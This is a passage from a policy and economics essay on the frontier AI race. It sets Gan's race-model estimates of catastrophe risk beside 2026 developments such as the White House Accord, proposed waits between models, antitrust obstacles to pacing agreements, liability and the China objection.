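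How much such a project helps depends on whether it adds to the private firms or replaces one. In the earlier example with 100 researchers, each firm puts 33% of its people into speed when there are two private firms and 40% when there are three. Suppose the third is instead a public project that puts only 10% of its people into speed. The two private firms then choose 36%, the public project wins about one race in eight, and the chance that the winner's system is unsafe is about 33%. That is lower than the 40% with three private firms, but no better than with two private firms and no public project.

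### Publishing the findings

Immediate publication of all capability findings would end both the repeated research and the contest for leadership. In Gan's model, each laboratory's research would then move all of them forward together, so each would weigh the whole industry's hazard against the benefit of arriving sooner, as it would under a common rule. The probability of catastrophe is 12% if only the contest is removed, and 6% under either ideal publication or the common rule.

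Small departures from the ideal restart the race. A laboratory that publishes six months late can hold a six-month lead, which in the calibration multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about 1.6.

Publication also lowers the cost of entry, so it may bring in more laboratories, each with its own chance of an accident. If a finding helps someone misuse a model, its publisher cannot take it back. These objections apply less to safety findings, which rivals could share without giving away how to build a stronger model. Sharing them would save some duplicated work, but laboratories could still gain by being first.

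### One careful laboratory or a common rule

Gan compares one laboratory slowing down alone with a rule that binds all three laboratories. Without either, the research share is 50% and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Research share its rivals choose | Probability if only one is restrained | Probability if the rule binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
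| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Even a laboratory that almost stops its capability research achieves only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would. Its rivals slow down only a little.

A smaller step back could even make rivals speed up. In Gan's model, rivals slow in response only if the prize for leadership is large compared with the business each company keeps whether or not it wins. With two laboratories, the rival always slows. With three, the prize must be more than three times that business, and with four, more than eight times. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a firm that credibly commits to caution will lead others to slow down. In Gan's model, getting others to follow becomes harder as the number of laboratories grows.

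A voluntary agreement among all the laboratories would not hold either. A racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard enough, and at the slow agreed pace the reduction is far too small. Each laboratory would therefore gain by secretly speeding up, so the agreement needs inspection and penalties.

The slow pace under the common rule would also make people wait more than four years longer for any benefits of the technology, a drawback that Gan's model omits because it has no customers. A milder rule that delays arrival by at most twelve months leaves the probability of catastrophe at 47%.

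Sutton's model of competition in quality gives a rough idea of how much a cap on research spending would cost customers. In the $160 billion market, four firms each spend $10 billion on research. Suppose a rule caps that at $5 billion. A fifth firm can now cover its costs and enters, but total research spending still falls from $40 billion to $25 billion, and products are about 14% worse. Buyers lose some $14 billion even after the fifth firm brings prices down, while the firms gain $7 billion, so the cap is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about $7 billion of harm.

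The firms gain from the cap even if their products are perfectly safe, because each spends less on research without falling behind the others. Their support for a cap is therefore poor evidence that one is needed.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that each company is to set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord is not legally enforceable, and the chief executive of Microsoft attended but did not sign.

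It sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits might still lead companies to do more safety work. Gan estimates that if all three laboratories raised their safety share from 5% to 25% of computing, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. They would also take computing from their customers and raise capability research from 50% to 75% of computing, since greater safety makes haste less risky for them. With the same safety effort and a common rule on pace, the probability of catastrophe would be 4%.

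Better methods have a similar effect. If safety research became 25% more productive and the pace stayed the same, the probability would fall to 63%. But the laboratories would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%. Audits are therefore valuable in the model, though the faster race offsets about a quarter of this gain.

### Calls for a speed limit

Calls for stronger measures have come from inside the companies. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that week, accusing it and OpenAI of racing. Ya Libnan reports that by late November many employees at both companies believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released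 safely.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, which matters more when many developers can build it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), his proposals include mandatory risk assessments, testing that lets the government block unsafe models, and embedded evaluators. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work. Amodei rejects a full pause. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

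OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact on human control. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, which illustrates the competition a company would face if it waited alone. Congress had passed none of the proposals by the end of November. Tam's *United States* describes state laws that partly fill the gap. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

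Critics suspect that the leaders want rules that protect them. This is more plausible for audits and licences than for the proposed wait. Companies behind the frontier have no new frontier model to hold back, so a wait would slow the leaders most and give followers time to catch up. But it would also make it harder for the leaders to overtake one another, since they would all move at the same speed. Lobbying is another reason to doubt the critics' suspicion. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

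### Agreements between rivals

The laboratories could agree on a pace until a law sets one, but the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement, and that the existing statute on cooperative research offers only partial protection. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

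Officials were unreceptive to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were seeking barriers to protect themselves from competition, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Other current and former officials think that existing law already allows rivals to work together on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for an exemption just to discuss safety.

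A 2014 policy lets companies share information about cyber threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that it does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* recalls a similar European case, in which carmakers worked together on reducing emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid about a billion dollars in fines. Clubic also quotes John Bergmayer of the group Public Knowledge, who says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement cuts output, whatever its stated purpose. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, tells Clubic he thinks that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the end. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit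 over alleged coordination to slow AI, so a court may have to decide.

Gan supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or sales, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Amodei's proposed wait is a limit on research, because a company could keep selling a new model while it waited to use that model to build the next one. An agreement to postpone releases would keep products from customers and look much more like a cartel. If Congress imposed the wait by statute, companies would not need to agree with one another.

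### Making laboratories pay for harm

Liability makes each laboratory pay for the harm it does, so a careful newcomer pays less than a reckless one. It also reduces entry. If each firm in the seven-firm market causes $1.4 million of expected harm and has to pay for all of it, four firms enter instead of seven. That is still more than the best number, two, because liability does not correct for business stealing.

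Choi and colleagues find that a firm liable for all the harm from a launch would wait too long to launch. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of a firm's profit, the firm receives a third of the benefit, so it should pay for a third of the harm. The right liability makes two rivals' joint interest match society's, but each may still launch early to take customers from the other. Choi and colleagues would therefore also weaken the advantage of going first, for example by supporting open models. Where that falls short, they see a case for direct regulation based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act.

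The larger weakness of liability is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. A third of a $1 trillion disaster is about $333 billion, two and a half times the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in September. After the worst catastrophes, there might be no court left to enforce payment. Liability therefore suits harms like the break-ins of 2026, where the victim is identifiable and the company can pay the damages, better than it suits the failures in the race models.

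### Laboratories outside the rule

The most common objection to an American speed limit is that China would not observe it. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." In response, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on remote access to data centres, protection of models and research secrets, and a crackdown on distillation, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Protecting research secrets is nearly the opposite of publishing findings, so a government that wanted both remedies would have to share research at home while keeping it from leaving the country.

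Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers kept their speed, a six-month lead would cover two or three waits of 60 to 90 days, and a twelve-month lead would cover four to six. In Gan's calibration, a common rule that limits delay to twelve months reduces danger about two-fifths as much as one with no limit, and a twelve-month delay would use up even a twelve-month lead.

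However, to the extent that Chinese developers progress by copying American models, slower progress in America would slow them too, and the American lead would last longer than the arithmetic suggests. Only an agreement that included them would slow the progress they make through their own discoveries. Choi and colleagues point to the nuclear cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Training runs are harder to count than missiles, but they need large data centres and chips that few companies make, so inspectors could start by monitoring those.
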